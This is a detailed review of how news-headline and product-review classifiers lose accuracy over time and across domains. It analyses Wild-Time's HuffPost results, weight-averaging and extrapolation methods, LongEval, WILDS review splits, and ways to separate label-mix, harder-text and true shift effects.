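Wild-Time's averages don't show when classifiers lose accuracy, but they can be used to estimate the minimum loss in the first year. Yao and colleagues found that HuffPost accuracy was highest in the first test year. Accuracy averaged 70.42% over three years, with a minimum of 68.71%, so it cannot have exceeded 73.8% in the first. The classifier had therefore lost at least 5.6 points within a year of the end of its training data, compared with an average loss of nine points over the three years.

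Kim and colleagues trained BERT only on headlines from 2012, and its PDR rose from 7.87 on 2013 headlines to 33.62 on 2017 headlines. That is an average of 6.7 points for each year after 2012, but the increase was uneven. PDR rose by almost 13 points between 2013 and 2014 and did not rise in the following year. A team that tested its classifier only on headlines from 2014 and 2015 might have concluded that the loss had stopped growing.

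The two studies have roughly similar results for the first year, when Wild-Time's loss of at least 5.6 points is a PDR of at least 7.0. Wild-Time's PDR for its worst year, up to three years after the cut-off, is 13.5, against about 20 for Kim and colleagues at two and three years. Wild-Time's classifier learned from four years of headlines instead of one, which may have made it rely less on any single year's events. But the gap could also have other causes, because the two studies use different test years and Kim and colleagues score the target data on only three categories.

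### Can old models predict a better new one?

A team that retrains its model every year accumulates saved models, and the changes between them might help predict the next model's weights. Madaan and colleagues tested this idea. In their setup, each year's model starts from the previous year's weights and trains only on the new year's data. The team then prepares a model for the future from the saved weights, with no old data to retrain on and no future data to tune with.

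If θ_t stands for the weights of the model from year t, the simplest choice is to keep using θ_t, the latest model. Madaan and colleagues compared that with three ways of building a new set of weights:

- Averaging takes a weighted mean of the saved models, Σ α_i θ_i, where the weights α_i are positive and add up to 1.
- Downscaling shrinks the latest model to α θ_t, with α between 0 and 1, on the theory that large weights make a model overconfident about data that have since changed.
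- Extrapolation continues the latest change: θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_{t−1}).

They choose α by going back a year and finding the value that would have worked best for the present year. They criticise earlier studies for tuning such settings on future data, which a real team would not have.

In the rolling test on HuffPost over the next three years, the latest model scored 70.59%, standard training on all the data so far 69.37%, averaging 68.84% and extrapolation 66.27%. Downscaling scored 70.60%, but only because the tuning always chose α = 1, which leaves the model unchanged. On paper titles, the latest model led by more, with 47.34% against 41.10% for averaging and 40.72% for extrapolation. No method consistently beat the latest model across the datasets, which also included photographs, satellite images and news summaries.

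Extrapolating a neural network's weights is difficult because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same predictions, so the change in weights from one year to the next can reflect accidents of training as well as changes in the world. Madaan and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data whose true rule changed smoothly over time. Extrapolation worked well for a linear model but not for a small neural network. On the news summaries, they also tuned α on future data, which would not be available in practice. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, meaning that the best prediction sometimes came from moving the weights back towards earlier ones.

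### A study that reports gains

In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) report improvements on the same two text tasks. Their method, TEA, trains a base model on all the source years together, then fine-tunes it on one year at a time, from 2015 back to 2012, to produce one "expert" per year. A penalty keeps the weights from moving far during fine-tuning, so the experts all stay close to the base model.

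TEA then decides how much each expert should count. It reduces the differences between the experts and the base model to a few main directions of change, and uses ARIMA, a standard method for extending a time series, to forecast where the next year will fall along each direction. If d_i is the distance from expert i to the forecast point and d_max is the largest of these distances, the expert's weight is:

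α_i = (d_max − d_i)^r / Σ_j (d_max − d_j)^r

Setting r to 5 gives the nearest experts most of the weight and the farthest expert none. The final classifier is the weighted average of the experts.

For HuffPost, this forecast is based on very little data. Four training years give four points per series, and the version of ARIMA that Liu and colleagues use works on the three differences between successive points.

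TEA's gains on HuffPost are correspondingly small. On data from 2016 to 2018, standard training scored 71.50% and TEA 72.12%. In a second setting, where the data arrives year by year and the method may keep 10% of the old data, ordinary incremental training scored 71.98% and TEA 72.40%. The gain on paper titles is larger, from 52.38% to 55.23% with all the data available. The improvement of "up to 69%" that Liu and colleagues report comes from an image task.

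Standard training, the baseline, also scored higher on HuffPost in Liu and colleagues' tests (71.50%) than in Wild-Time (70.42%), with the same network and the same years. That difference of about one point is larger than TEA's gain. One likely cause is that Liu and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data instead of five or six. On paper titles, where they trained for five passes, standard and incremental training scored almost the same, at 52.38% and 52.43%. The large advantage of incremental training in Wild-Time may therefore have come mostly from stopping training too early, although Liu and colleagues also moved the cut-off for paper titles back by a year.

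### Do the two studies conflict?

Madaan and colleagues found that averaging old models hurts, and Liu and colleagues found that it helps, but they averaged different kinds of models. Madaan and colleagues averaged a chain of models, each trained further on new data only. Liu and colleagues' method, TEA, averages models that all start from one base already trained on every source year. Liu and colleagues write that averaging models from ordinary incremental training fails because the weights end up too far apart. TEA avoids that problem but requires keeping old data, which Madaan and colleagues' setup does not allow.

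The studies also agree that recent data matter most. On paper titles, TEA's expert for the final training year scored 54.57% by itself, achieving more than three-quarters of TEA's gain over standard training without any averaging or forecasting. On HuffPost, the final-year expert scored 71.33%, slightly below standard training.

On HuffPost, TEA beats incremental training, the baseline closest to Madaan and colleagues' latest model, by 0.42 points. That is about half the standard deviation they report between runs of that model (0.81), so the lead is too small to contradict other results. The gain on paper titles is more convincing, but Liu and colleagues tried only one cut-off year per dataset, and Madaan and colleagues did not include TEA. The evidence would be stronger if TEA also won in a rolling test.

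Both studies support continuing to train a news classifier on new headlines. Where the old data are still available, trying a method like TEA takes little extra computing time. On HuffPost it took 3.23 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3.05 for standard training.

### Six to nineteen years of tweets and reviews

HuffPost covers only seven years and one publisher. Alkhalifa and colleagues used mostly longer records and took more care to isolate the effect of time. Their corpora are tweets for or against gender equality (2014 to 2019), positive or negative tweets (2013 to 2020), and one-star or five-star Amazon book reviews (2000 to 2018). They kept the number of texts and the proportion of each label the same in every year, which removes label-prior shift from the results.

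They trained a classifier on each year and tested it on every year, including earlier ones. They then averaged macro-F1 over all pairs of years with the same temporal gap, which is the test year minus the training year. In the gender-equality data, for example, a gap of +2 covers training on 2014 and testing on 2016, training on 2015 and testing on 2017, and so on.

Accuracy loss depended more on the topic of the corpus than on the choice of classifier. On the gender-equality tweets, even BERT, the best of the six text representations tested, lost more than 10% at a gap of +5 years and more than 15% at −5 years. Each figure comes from a single pair of years, because only 2014 and 2019 are five years apart. The general sentiment tweets lost much less. Classifiers trained on old book reviews did as well on newer ones as on reviews from their own year, and sometimes slightly better even at gaps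 of more than ten years.

Alkhalifa and colleagues attribute this contrast to vocabulary. The gender-equality tweets had the highest proportions of words entering and leaving use, while the vocabulary of the book reviews shrank over time, so later reviews had fewer unfamiliar words. Accuracy on the reviews may also have stayed stable partly because the task is easy, since one-star and five-star reviews are the clearest cases and the way reviewers express these opinions has not changed much.

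Alkhalifa and colleagues also looked for a way to predict performance loss without new labels. Their familiarity score is the number of words shared by the training and test vocabularies divided by the number found only in the test vocabulary. Its correlation with macro-F1 was 0.54 for the gender-equality tweets, 0.49 for the sentiment tweets and 0.58 for the book reviews. The score therefore explains about a quarter to a third of the variation in macro-F1, so it can suggest when a classifier needs checking but is too weak to replace the check.

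Six classification algorithms lost performance in much the same pattern, and the model that scored best in its own year usually remained the best later. This agrees with the Wild-Time results on HuffPost. Models that start with higher scores have not been shown to lose performance more slowly.

### The LongEval competition

A shared competition gives a further check, because the organisers set the test and the entrants do not see its answers. LongEval ran in 2023 as part of CLEF, a European series of evaluation campaigns. Entrants received about 50,000 English tweets from 2016, labelled automatically as positive or negative, and had to classify hand-labelled tweets from 2016, 2018 and 2021. Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023), in *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, describe the winning entry, a fine-tuned T5, which is a model that both reads and writes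 text. They report these macro-F1 scores, some from tests after the competition closed:

| Model | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, base size (winner) | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.697 |
| T5, large size | 0.747 | 0.682 | 0.725 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| GPT-3 (babbage), fine-tuned | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.675 |
| GPT-3 (davinci), given instructions but no examples | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.647 |

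The winner did better on tweets five years away than on tweets two years away, so the age of the training data cannot be the only influence on its scores. The last row shows this more clearly. GPT-3 with instructions alone had no labelled tweets from 2016 to learn from, yet it lost a larger share of its score than the winner did. Its prompts may have worked less well on later tweets for some other reason, such as that it often answered "neutral" when the task allowed only two labels, but the simplest explanation is that the later tweets were harder. Medina-Alias and Şimşek found that the mix of topics had stayed broadly similar, except that news made up 8.4% of the 2021 test tweets against 4.5% in 2016, probably because of COVID-19.

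They also found that T5 learned the two-label format within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and that further training on 2016 tweets lowered its scores on the later sets. A team that checks only recent data when deciding when to stop could miss this effect. The HuffPost results don't support training less, however, because Liu and colleagues trained their baseline longer than Wild-Time's and it did better on later years.

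### Adjusting to new articles without new labels

Madaan and colleagues assume that the future is unseen. In practice, a team often has plenty of new articles and only lacks labels for them. *TARDIS* (Shin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses such unlabelled texts to adjust a classifier without retraining it. The method runs texts from the training period and the target period through the network and averages the internal representations for each period. Subtracting the training-period average from the target-period average gives a vector v. For each new text, the method replaces the representation h with h + αv, where α controls the direction and size of the adjustment.

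One of their tasks is to identify whether an article from 2012 to 2016 came from Fox News, the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*. They took small T5 models that other researchers had fine-tuned, each on a single year's data, and tested every model on all the years. Average accuracy rose from 78.54% to 79.00%, on test sets of only 213 articles per year. On the task of telling Democrats from Republicans by their tweets from 2015 to 2020, accuracy rose from 69.38% to 71.65%.

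The best α was positive for the political tweets and negative for the news articles, so the method helped with news by making new articles look more like old ones. Shin and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of shift. In the tweets, the balance of Democrats and Republicans changed greatly between years, and moving a text towards the new period helps the classifier adjust to the new balance. The three news publishers were equally common every year, so the change was in vocabulary, and moving an article back brings it closer to the language the classifier was trained on. Their experiments that varied label balance and vocabulary separately supported this explanation. The news result did not carry over when GPT-2 replaced T5, which suggests that correcting for new vocabulary depends heavily on the model.

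## How much of a measured drop is caused by the shift?

A classifier trained on HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2015 loses about nine points of accuracy on later headlines, but the drop alone does not show that changes in the news caused it. Several things can lower a target score, and they call for different responses.

A classifier may score lower on the target texts because they are harder for any classifier to sort. The label mix may have moved towards categories that are difficult to recognise. Editors may have changed their filing rules, so that a story they once put in Business now goes in Tech. The language may have changed, with new names and phrases that were not in the training data. Retraining on recent headlines helps with new language and filing rules, but it does little for headlines that are hard for every classifier.

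### Holding the test set fixed

The usual comparison tests one classifier on source data and then on target data. Koh and colleagues argue that this does not isolate the effect of a shift, because the two test sets may differ in difficulty. They prefer to hold the test set fixed and change the training data.

Their example is a WILDS task in which a model finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to detect. If the North American fields are denser, a model will score badly on them whether it was trained in Europe or North America.

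Let A(S→T) be the accuracy of a model trained on the source and tested on the target, and define A(S→S) and A(T→T) in the same way. The measured drop then splits into two parts:

A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The difference A(S→S) − A(T→T) shows roughly how much harder the target is, since each model is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. The difference A(T→T) − A(S→T) is the accuracy lost by training on the source instead of the target, and it is the only part of the drop that more robust training could recover. In an invented example, a classifier trained on the source scores 85% on the source and 70% on the target, while one trained on the target scores 80% on the target. Of the 15 points lost, 5 come from harder texts and 10 from the shift.

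Koh and colleagues call this comparison "test-to-test". A fair version needs about as many labelled target examples for training as there are source examples, and none of their ten datasets has that many. For four of the datasets, they use a "mixed-to-test" comparison instead. They replace some of the source examples in the training set with an equal number of target examples, then test on the remaining target examples. On the wheat photographs, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the model trained only on source examples scored 49.6%, so the shift caused a drop of at least 13.7 points.

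"At least" is a reasonable reading because a model trained on both distributions has to fit them at once, and a model trained only on the target might do better. This problem is worse when filing rules have changed, because the training data then contains similar texts with contradictory labels.

| Comparison | Trained on | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | Needs a great deal of labelled target data |
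| Mixed-to-test | Source and target | Target | May understate the cost of the shift |
| Train-to-train | Source | Source | Ignores differences in difficulty |
| Random split | Both, shuffled together | Both, shuffled together | Ignores differences in difficulty |
| Average | Source | All groups together, against the worst group | The worst group may be hard for any model |

Koh and colleagues accept the ordinary train-to-train comparison when the source and target contain many interchangeable groups. For example, their wildlife photographs come from 323 cameras, which they randomly assign to training or testing, so neither set should be much harder than the other. A benchmark that tests on future data can't assign years at random in this way. For Amazon reviews, Koh and colleagues use the average comparison because a single reviewer supplies too few examples for a test-to-test comparison.

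Training on the target sometimes shows that the shift did not cause the drop. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether pedestrians suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the gap. A lack of data could not explain the gap either, because models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing made the records for these groups noisier, which methods for handling distribution shift would not have fixed. They left the dataset out of WILDS.

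### When only the label mix moves

A change in the label mix can lower accuracy even when the classifier handles every category exactly as well as before. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the texts in class A and 60% of those in class B. The source is 80% A and 20% B, and the target is 40% A and 60% B:

Source accuracy = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%

Target accuracy = 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%

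The classifier's accuracy has fallen 12 points, a PDR of 14.3, which is higher than the 11.3 for HuffPost in Wild-Time. But nothing about either class has changed. The unweighted average of the two recalls is 75% in both periods, which is why many studies report such an average alongside accuracy.

When the recalls change too, a short formula separates the two effects. Let p_k and q_k be the shares of class k in the source and the target, and let r_k and r′_k be the classifier's recall on that class in each:

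acc_s − acc_t = Σ (p_k − q_k) r_k + Σ q_k (r_k − r′_k)

The sum with (p_k − q_k) is the mix effect, and the sum with (r_k − r′_k) is the within-class effect. If recall in the example also falls to 85% on class A and 50% on class B, target accuracy is 64%. Of the 20 points lost, 12 are the mix effect and 8 the within-class effect. Weighting the recall changes by the source mix instead of the target mix gives 14 and 6, so a study should state which mix it used.

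The formula needs only the recall for each category, with no extra training. Yao and colleagues plot how category shares change in every Wild-Time dataset, but they don't break down HuffPost accuracy by category.

Part of a mix effect is avoidable, because it comes from the classifier favouring categories that are common in the source. One standard correction multiplies each predicted probability by q_k / p_k and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives a text a 60% chance of being A and a 40% chance of being B, and the ratios are 0.5 for A and 3 for B. Multiplying gives 0.3 and 1.2, which rescale to 20% and 80%, so the predicted label changes from A to B. The correction assumes that the target mix is known, that the original probabilities are accurate and that texts within each class have not changed.

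Even after this correction, class B may be harder to classify than class A. A classifier trained on the target would face the same difficulty, so a test-to-test comparison would attribute that part of the drop to a harder target and the part caused by the outdated preference for A to the shift.

| What changed | Would retraining on target data help? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The texts are harder | Very little | A classifier trained on the target also scores low |
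| Difficult categories are more common | Partly, by correcting the outdated preference | Accuracy falls but recall within each category holds steady |
| Filing rules changed | Yes, if the new rules are consistent | People relabel old and new texts under one set of rules, and their labels disagree with the originals |
| Language changed | Yes | Recall falls although relabelling confirms the original labels |

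### Wild-Time's mixed split

Yao and colleagues ran a version of the mixed-to-test comparison. They trained a classifier on the training data from all years and tested it on the later years. The last two columns below use the formula for splitting a drop, with this mixed classifier in place of one trained only on the target.

| Task | Source-trained, source years | Mixed training, later years | Source-trained, later years | Points lost to harder texts | Points lost to the shift |
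|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost headlines | 79.40% | 78.11% | 70.42% | 1.29 | 7.69 |
| Paper titles | 53.78% | 52.12% | 45.94% | 1.66 | 6.18 |

At face value, the shift accounts for 86% of the drop on HuffPost and 79% of the drop on paper titles. On HuffPost, accuracy in the worst later year also rises from 68.71% to 76.87%.

The HuffPost figure depends on whether the mixed classifier trained on headlines it was later tested on. Yao and colleagues mark 90% of every year's headlines for training, including the years after the cut-off, and use all the headlines from a later year as its OOD test set. For 2016, they mark 10,548 of the 11,721 headlines for training and use all 11,721 for testing. This overlap does no harm in the main experiment, where the classifier trains only on headlines up to 2015. In the mixed split, however, 21,956 of the 24,397 test headlines could also be in the training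 data. Yao and colleagues mention no step to remove them when they describe the mixed split. The instructions for their published code list options for the main protocols but none for a mixed run, so they don't show whether the overlap was removed.

The scores themselves give a reason to doubt a complete overlap. Let s be the mixed classifier's accuracy on later headlines it trained on, and u its accuracy on the 10% it did not. Then:

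0.9 s + 0.1 u = 78.11

The mixed classifier should do at least as well on unseen later headlines as a classifier that trained on no later headlines, so u should be at least 70.42, which makes s at most 79.0. The mixed classifier would then be no better at headlines it trained on than the standard classifier was at unseen headlines from the years it trained on. But neural networks usually do clearly better on examples they have trained on, and 6,000 training steps would have covered this merged set more than three times. So either the overlap was smaller than the published split suggests, or the run was much shorter than usual.

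For paper titles, even a complete overlap between the training and test sets would matter little. Wild-Time's short training run draws only 384,000 titles from a merged set of about 1.85 million, so the classifier would have trained on about a fifth of the test titles, about once each.

Merging the HuffPost training data also enlarges the training set. The merged set has 57,514 headlines, 62% more than the 35,558 in the main experiment, unless Yao and colleagues removed some. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more headlines, whatever their date. Koh and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing source examples instead of adding to them.

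A clean rerun would take little compute. It would train the classifier on 35,558 headlines drawn from the training portions of all the years and test it only on the 2,438 later headlines that Wild-Time marks as held out. With that many test headlines, the standard error is about one percentage point, small enough to distinguish 78% from 70%.

Two other results in the same comparison should be read with caution. Yao and colleagues write that the gap between standard and mixed training is large on all tasks, but mixed training scored lower on predicting hospital readmissions, at 57.18% against 61.33%. For the yearbook-photo task, the comparison gives standard training a score of 81.98%, but in their main results that is the score for incremental fine-tuning, and standard training scored 79.50%. Neither discrepancy directly affects the HuffPost numbers.

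Yao and colleagues also used the mixed split to choose datasets, leaving out a precipitation-forecasting task on which mixed training raised accuracy only from 46.08% to 47.56%. This is sensible because a benchmark for shift has little purpose if training on target data hardly helps.

Even if the 7.69-point figure for HuffPost is about right, it combines the effects of everything a classifier can learn from recent headlines, including new words, new filing rules and new category proportions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that Wild-Time does not separate covariate shift from concept shift. The history of the corpus makes it possible to separate them partly.

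### How HuffPost's archive changed

Misra built the corpus by scraping the headline, summary, authors, date and category of each article in HuffPost's online archive. The label is therefore the section where the site had placed the article, and any change in the site's sections also changes the labels.

The archive also has fewer than 200 headlines a month after May 2018, down from roughly 2,600. A test on headlines from 2020 would cover only the small part of HuffPost's output that is in the archive, and nobody has shown that this part is typical.

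Wild-Time stops in 2018, but the problem still affects its final test year. The 2018 accuracy, which makes up a third of the average score, comes from about five months of headlines. Almost none of them are from the second half of the year, when subjects such as the American football season and end-of-year film releases get more coverage.

In the 191,939 headlines from the corpus that Wang and Feizi (2023) used in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, most of the 41 categories appear in only some of the 71 months. They chose the period, February 2012 to December 2017, following Misra's advice to avoid the years with few headlines.

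The most striking case is politics, the largest category in the corpus, with 32,739 headlines up to 2018. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* reports no politics headlines in 2012 or 2013 and thousands in each full year from 2014 on. The United States held a presidential election in 2012, so a large American news site is very unlikely to have published nothing about politics. One of the headlines that Yao and colleagues use to illustrate the HuffPost task is about the failure of an app used by Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and it is labelled Tech. At least some political stories from the early years are therefore in the corpus under other categories, and others may be missing from the archive.

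The move towards politics between 2013 and 2017 partly reflects a change in how HuffPost filed or archived its articles, since the category goes from zero to the largest in the corpus. Misra takes the move as evidence of a shift in world events, and some of it probably is, because the 2016 election and the Trump presidency produced a great deal of political news. HuffPost is still a poorer example of label-prior shift than it appears from the raw counts.

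### Renamed and overlapping categories

Several pairs of categories mean nearly the same thing. The counts below come from Misra and from *Text Classification*, an online notebook that analyses the same corpus.

| Category | Headlines | Similar category | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness | 17,945 | Healthy Living | 6,694 |
| Parenting | 8,791 | Parents | 3,955 |
| World News | 3,299 | Worldpost | 2,579 |
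| Arts & Culture | 1,339 | Culture & Arts | 1,074 |

Parenting is the strongest case for a renaming. *The Algebra of Narratives* reports no Parenting headlines after 2014, and HuffPost probably replaced the category with Parents. Wellness was among the leading categories in 2013 but not in 2017, which would fit a replacement by Healthy Living but doesn't prove it. For the other two pairs, the names are the only evidence here. Every headline has a date, so anyone with the corpus can list the first and last month of each category to see whether one section followed the other, which would be a renaming, or both ran at the same time as overlapping categories.

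Suppose a classifier trained on 2013 headlines reads a 2016 headline about getting toddlers to sleep and returns Parenting, but the correct label is Parents. The benchmark counts an error, although the headline's subject and language pose no problem and the classifier's judgement is arguably sound. This is concept shift caused by a decision about the layout of a website. An evaluator can fix it by merging the two labels before training. Merging sections that overlap needs more thought, because editors may have distinguished between them in a way that matters to readers.

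### What keeping the lasting categories hides

Wild-Time avoids these problems by keeping only the 11 categories present in every year. This filter removes Parenting, Politics and all the pairs in the table, so renamed sections don't lower the classifier's score. It is a reasonable way to isolate changes in language.

The filter also makes the benchmark easier than a real news team's task. A team working at the end of 2015 could not have known which of its categories would survive until 2018. It would have trained on all of them, then had to deal with the ones that closed and the new ones that opened. The filter removes both kinds, so the published drop leaves out any loss caused by reorganising the site.

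Even when a category survives the filter, editors may change which stories they put in it. An editor who put a story about a campaign's app in Tech in 2012 might have put a similar story in Politics in 2016. Wild-Time would then drop the later story along with the rest of Politics, and Tech would contain fewer political stories than before.

The proportions of the surviving categories also change. *The Algebra of Narratives* resamples the headlines to a constant number per week while preserving each category's share, so its counts give approximate ratios between categories in a given year. In 2012, there were about five Travel headlines for each Entertainment headline. By 2016, there were eight Entertainment headlines for each Travel headline, and by 2018 there were 23.

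Before resampling, the corpus up to 2018 has 16,058 Entertainment headlines and 9,887 Travel headlines. If Travel was at most an eighth the size of Entertainment from 2016 to 2018, it had no more than about 2,000 headlines in those years, or 8% of Wild-Time's later headlines. The remaining 7,900 or so must date from 2012 to 2015 and make up at least 20% of the headlines from those years. Travel's share therefore fell by at least 12 percentage points between the source and the target.

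The mix effect depends on how well the classifier recognised Travel, which Yao and colleagues do not report. If its recall was 90% on Travel and 70% on the categories that took its place (both figures are invented), the change in mix would lower accuracy by 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the nine-point drop. The mixed split suggests a smaller effect, because a classifier trained on all years scored only 1.29 points below the source-year result, although it too would face fewer easy Travel headlines in the later test set. Either the mix effect is small, or overlap between training and test headlines inflated the mixed score, or the later headlines are easier in some other way. Publishing recall by category for each year would largely show how much of the drop comes from the mix.

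### A baseline that did not learn

Any attempt to explain a drop assumes that the classifier worked on the source to begin with. One of Wild-Time's own experiments fails this condition. To test whether their comparison of training methods depends on the amount of data, Yao and colleagues trained on 30% of each source year instead of 90%. These are the results for standard training:

| Task | Training share | Source years | Later years |
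|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost headlines | 90% | 79.40% | 70.42% |
| HuffPost headlines | 30% | 15.86% | 12.32% |
| Paper titles | 90% | 53.78% | 45.94% |
| Paper titles | 30% | 53.55% | 46.07% |

Random guessing among 11 categories would be right about 9% of the time. About a quarter of Wild-Time's HuffPost headlines are in the Entertainment category, so always answering "Entertainment" would be right about 25% of the time over the whole dataset. The fine-tuned network did worse than that, as did all ten training methods in the experiment, whose accuracies on later headlines ranged from 11.4% to 15.5%.

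The shift cannot be the cause, because accuracy on the source years collapsed as well. A lack of data is also unlikely to be the cause, since a 30% share still leaves about 11,850 headlines, more than 1,000 per category on average, and 6,000 steps would cover them 16 times. A fault in the run is more plausible, such as training that never started learning or a mismatch between the labels and the network's outputs. Yao and colleagues do not comment on the result. They write that standard training still outperforms the other approaches, but seven of the other nine methods scored higher on the later HuffPost headlines.

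A drop calculated from such a classifier can make it look robust, fragile or even improved by the shift. Standard training lost only 3.5 points between the source and later years, so it would look much more robust than the properly trained classifier, which lost nine. But its PDR was 22.3, against 11.3 for the properly trained classifier, so by that measure it would look about twice as fragile. A-GEM, which rehearses stored examples, rose from 13.07% on the source years to 15.53% on the later ones, so it would appear to have improved over time.

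Scores on the paper titles barely changed when the classifier was trained on 30% of the data, but this is weak evidence about how much data the task requires. Training draws only 384,000 titles in either case, and the reduced training set still contained about 339,000, so the classifier saw nearly as many different titles as it had with the full set.

Anyone who reports a drop can guard against the HuffPost failure by listing the source accuracy next to the accuracy of always choosing the most common category. This baseline needs only the label counts, so it can be calculated before training. A classifier that cannot beat it on its own source data has no accuracy above the baseline to lose under a shift.

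## Which shifts do review datasets contain?

Reviews change over the years as news does, and they also differ between products, languages and writers. Classifiers have nevertheless lost less accuracy over time on star ratings than on news topics. Koh and colleagues tested classifiers on reviews written up to six years after the training data, and the classifiers lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy on Amazon and three on Yelp. The estimated loss for HuffPost headlines in Wild-Time is between seven and eight points. Some recent studies report losses of more than fifty points on reviews, but these come from misleading cues that the researchers planted in the text.

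### Three meanings of "sentiment shift"

"Sentiment shift" can refer to three different changes. In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, the classifier predicts product type, and the source and target data differ in sentiment. In most other benchmarks, the classifier predicts sentiment, while the product, website or writer changes. Sometimes only the share of positive reviews changes, which is a label-prior shift.

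One of the Amazon reviews that Koh and colleagues print begins "I am disappointed in the quality of these", and its writer plans to go back to using foil. If the product was kitchenware, the correct label for this review would be:

| What differs between source and target | Example | Label of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4–5 star reviews, then 1–2 star reviews | Kitchen |
| Product, website or writer | Book reviews, then kitchenware reviews | 1 star |
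| Share of positive reviews | 80% positive, then 40% positive | Negative |

The word "disappointed" strongly indicates a low star rating but is irrelevant to the type of product. Training a classifier to ignore emotional language would therefore help on Kim and colleagues' product classification task but make a star classifier much worse. A shop could encounter their kind of shift if it trained a product classifier on mostly favourable public reviews and then used it to sort complaints.

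BERT had more trouble detecting unknown classes on that task than on any other in the suite, and the class "other" may have contributed. The corpus by Keung and colleagues has 30 named product types and an "other" category for everything else. The split by Kim and colleagues has 31 classes, so it presumably includes "other". That class mixes unrelated products, which makes it hard to learn as a common class and hard to flag as an unknown one.

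The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus contains no natural shift in the share of positive reviews, because Keung and colleagues sampled it so that each star rating makes up 20% of the reviews in every language. A researcher could create such a shift by resampling.

### New products

Researchers have long trained sentiment classifiers on reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of another. Koh and colleagues cite Blitzer and colleagues (2007) as an early example, and note that researchers now use datasets from that period less, partly because they are small by modern standards. Other benchmarks pair sentiment datasets from separate sources, so the writers also differ, and often the labelling rules do too.

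Koh and colleagues ran the product experiment on a larger scale. They fine-tuned BERT to predict star ratings from up to a million Amazon reviews in four categories (books, films and television, home and kitchen, and electronics) and tested it on 23 others. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from the four training categories. On the unseen categories, accuracy ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards, and it was above 75.4% in most. The classifier had not trained on gift card reviews, so they must be easy to rate.

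To remove such differences in difficulty, they also trained a classifier on each target category. On clothing, shoes and jewellery, the classifier trained on that category scored 83.0% and the one trained on the other four scored 75.2%, a loss of 7.8 points. The loss was 2.0 points on pet supplies, and most other categories had smaller losses or none. But some categories had far fewer than a million reviews to train on, which may have lowered the scores of the classifiers trained on them and hidden part of the loss.

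A second comparison used the same number of training reviews but took them all from books. Training on four categories instead of one raised accuracy on 20 of the 23 unseen categories, and the average gain across all 23 was 1.5 points. Accuracy did not improve on the Kindle Store category, as one would expect, because the store sells electronic books. Koh and colleagues left the category split out of WILDS because the losses were not consistently large.

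### New reviewers

The official Amazon task in WILDS tests a star-rating classifier on reviewers who wrote none of the training reviews. Koh and colleagues kept only reviewers with at least 150 reviews after filtering. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 reviewers, and the test set has 75 reviews by each of 1,334 others. Their main text gives 5,008 training reviewers, but that would average about 49 reviews each, below the stated minimum of 75.

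The official score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues chose this measure because a classifier can do well on average and still fail many users. They took it from research on federated learning, which trains one model across many users' devices. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, so using the single worst reviewer would be less stable because one unusual person could decide the score.

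| Test reviewers | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| New | 71.9% | 53.8% |

Scores were 2.8 points lower on average for new reviewers than for familiar ones, and 3.5 points lower at the 10th percentile. The gap between the average and the 10th percentile is much larger, at 17.4 points for familiar reviewers and 18.1 for new ones. The task therefore mainly measures differences between reviewers, whether or not the classifier has seen their reviews before. Chance alone would produce 6.5 of the 18.1 points.

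Giving each star rating equal weight in training lowered the 10th-percentile score to 52.0%, so the uneven mix of ratings doesn't explain the gap. Three methods designed for distribution shift, CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO, scored between 52.4% and 53.3%, all slightly below standard training. With 75 reviews per person, one review is worth 1.33 points, so each method was within about one review of standard training at the 10th percentile.

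The filtering also limits what the task represents, because people with 150 or more reviews are unusual customers. A classifier may do better or worse on someone who reviews one product a year.

Koh and colleagues tried the same design on Yelp, with about a million training reviews by 11,856 people and 25 test reviews from each of 1,600 other people. Average accuracy was 71.5%, and accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers was 56.0%. Random variation alone would put the 10th percentile at about 60.1%, even if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer. With 25 reviews per person, one review is four percentage points, so the gap is only about one review. Accuracy at the 10th percentile was also 56.0% for reviewers in the training data. They left this split out as well.

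### Later years

To test shift over time, Koh and colleagues trained BERT on 1,000,000 Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on 20,000 from 2014 to 2018. Its accuracy averaged 76.0% and was 75.4% in its worst year. Another classifier, which they trained on reviews from 2014 to 2018, did better every year, but by at most 1.1 points, in 2018.

The Yelp version used 1,000,000 reviews from 2006 to 2013 for training and 20,000 from 2014 to 2019 for testing. Accuracy was 71.4% on reviews from the training years and 76.0% on the later ones, which were easier to rate. This difference in difficulty hid a loss of about three points. On reviews from 2018, the classifier scored 76.7%, while one trained on reviews from 2014 to 2019 scored 79.6%.

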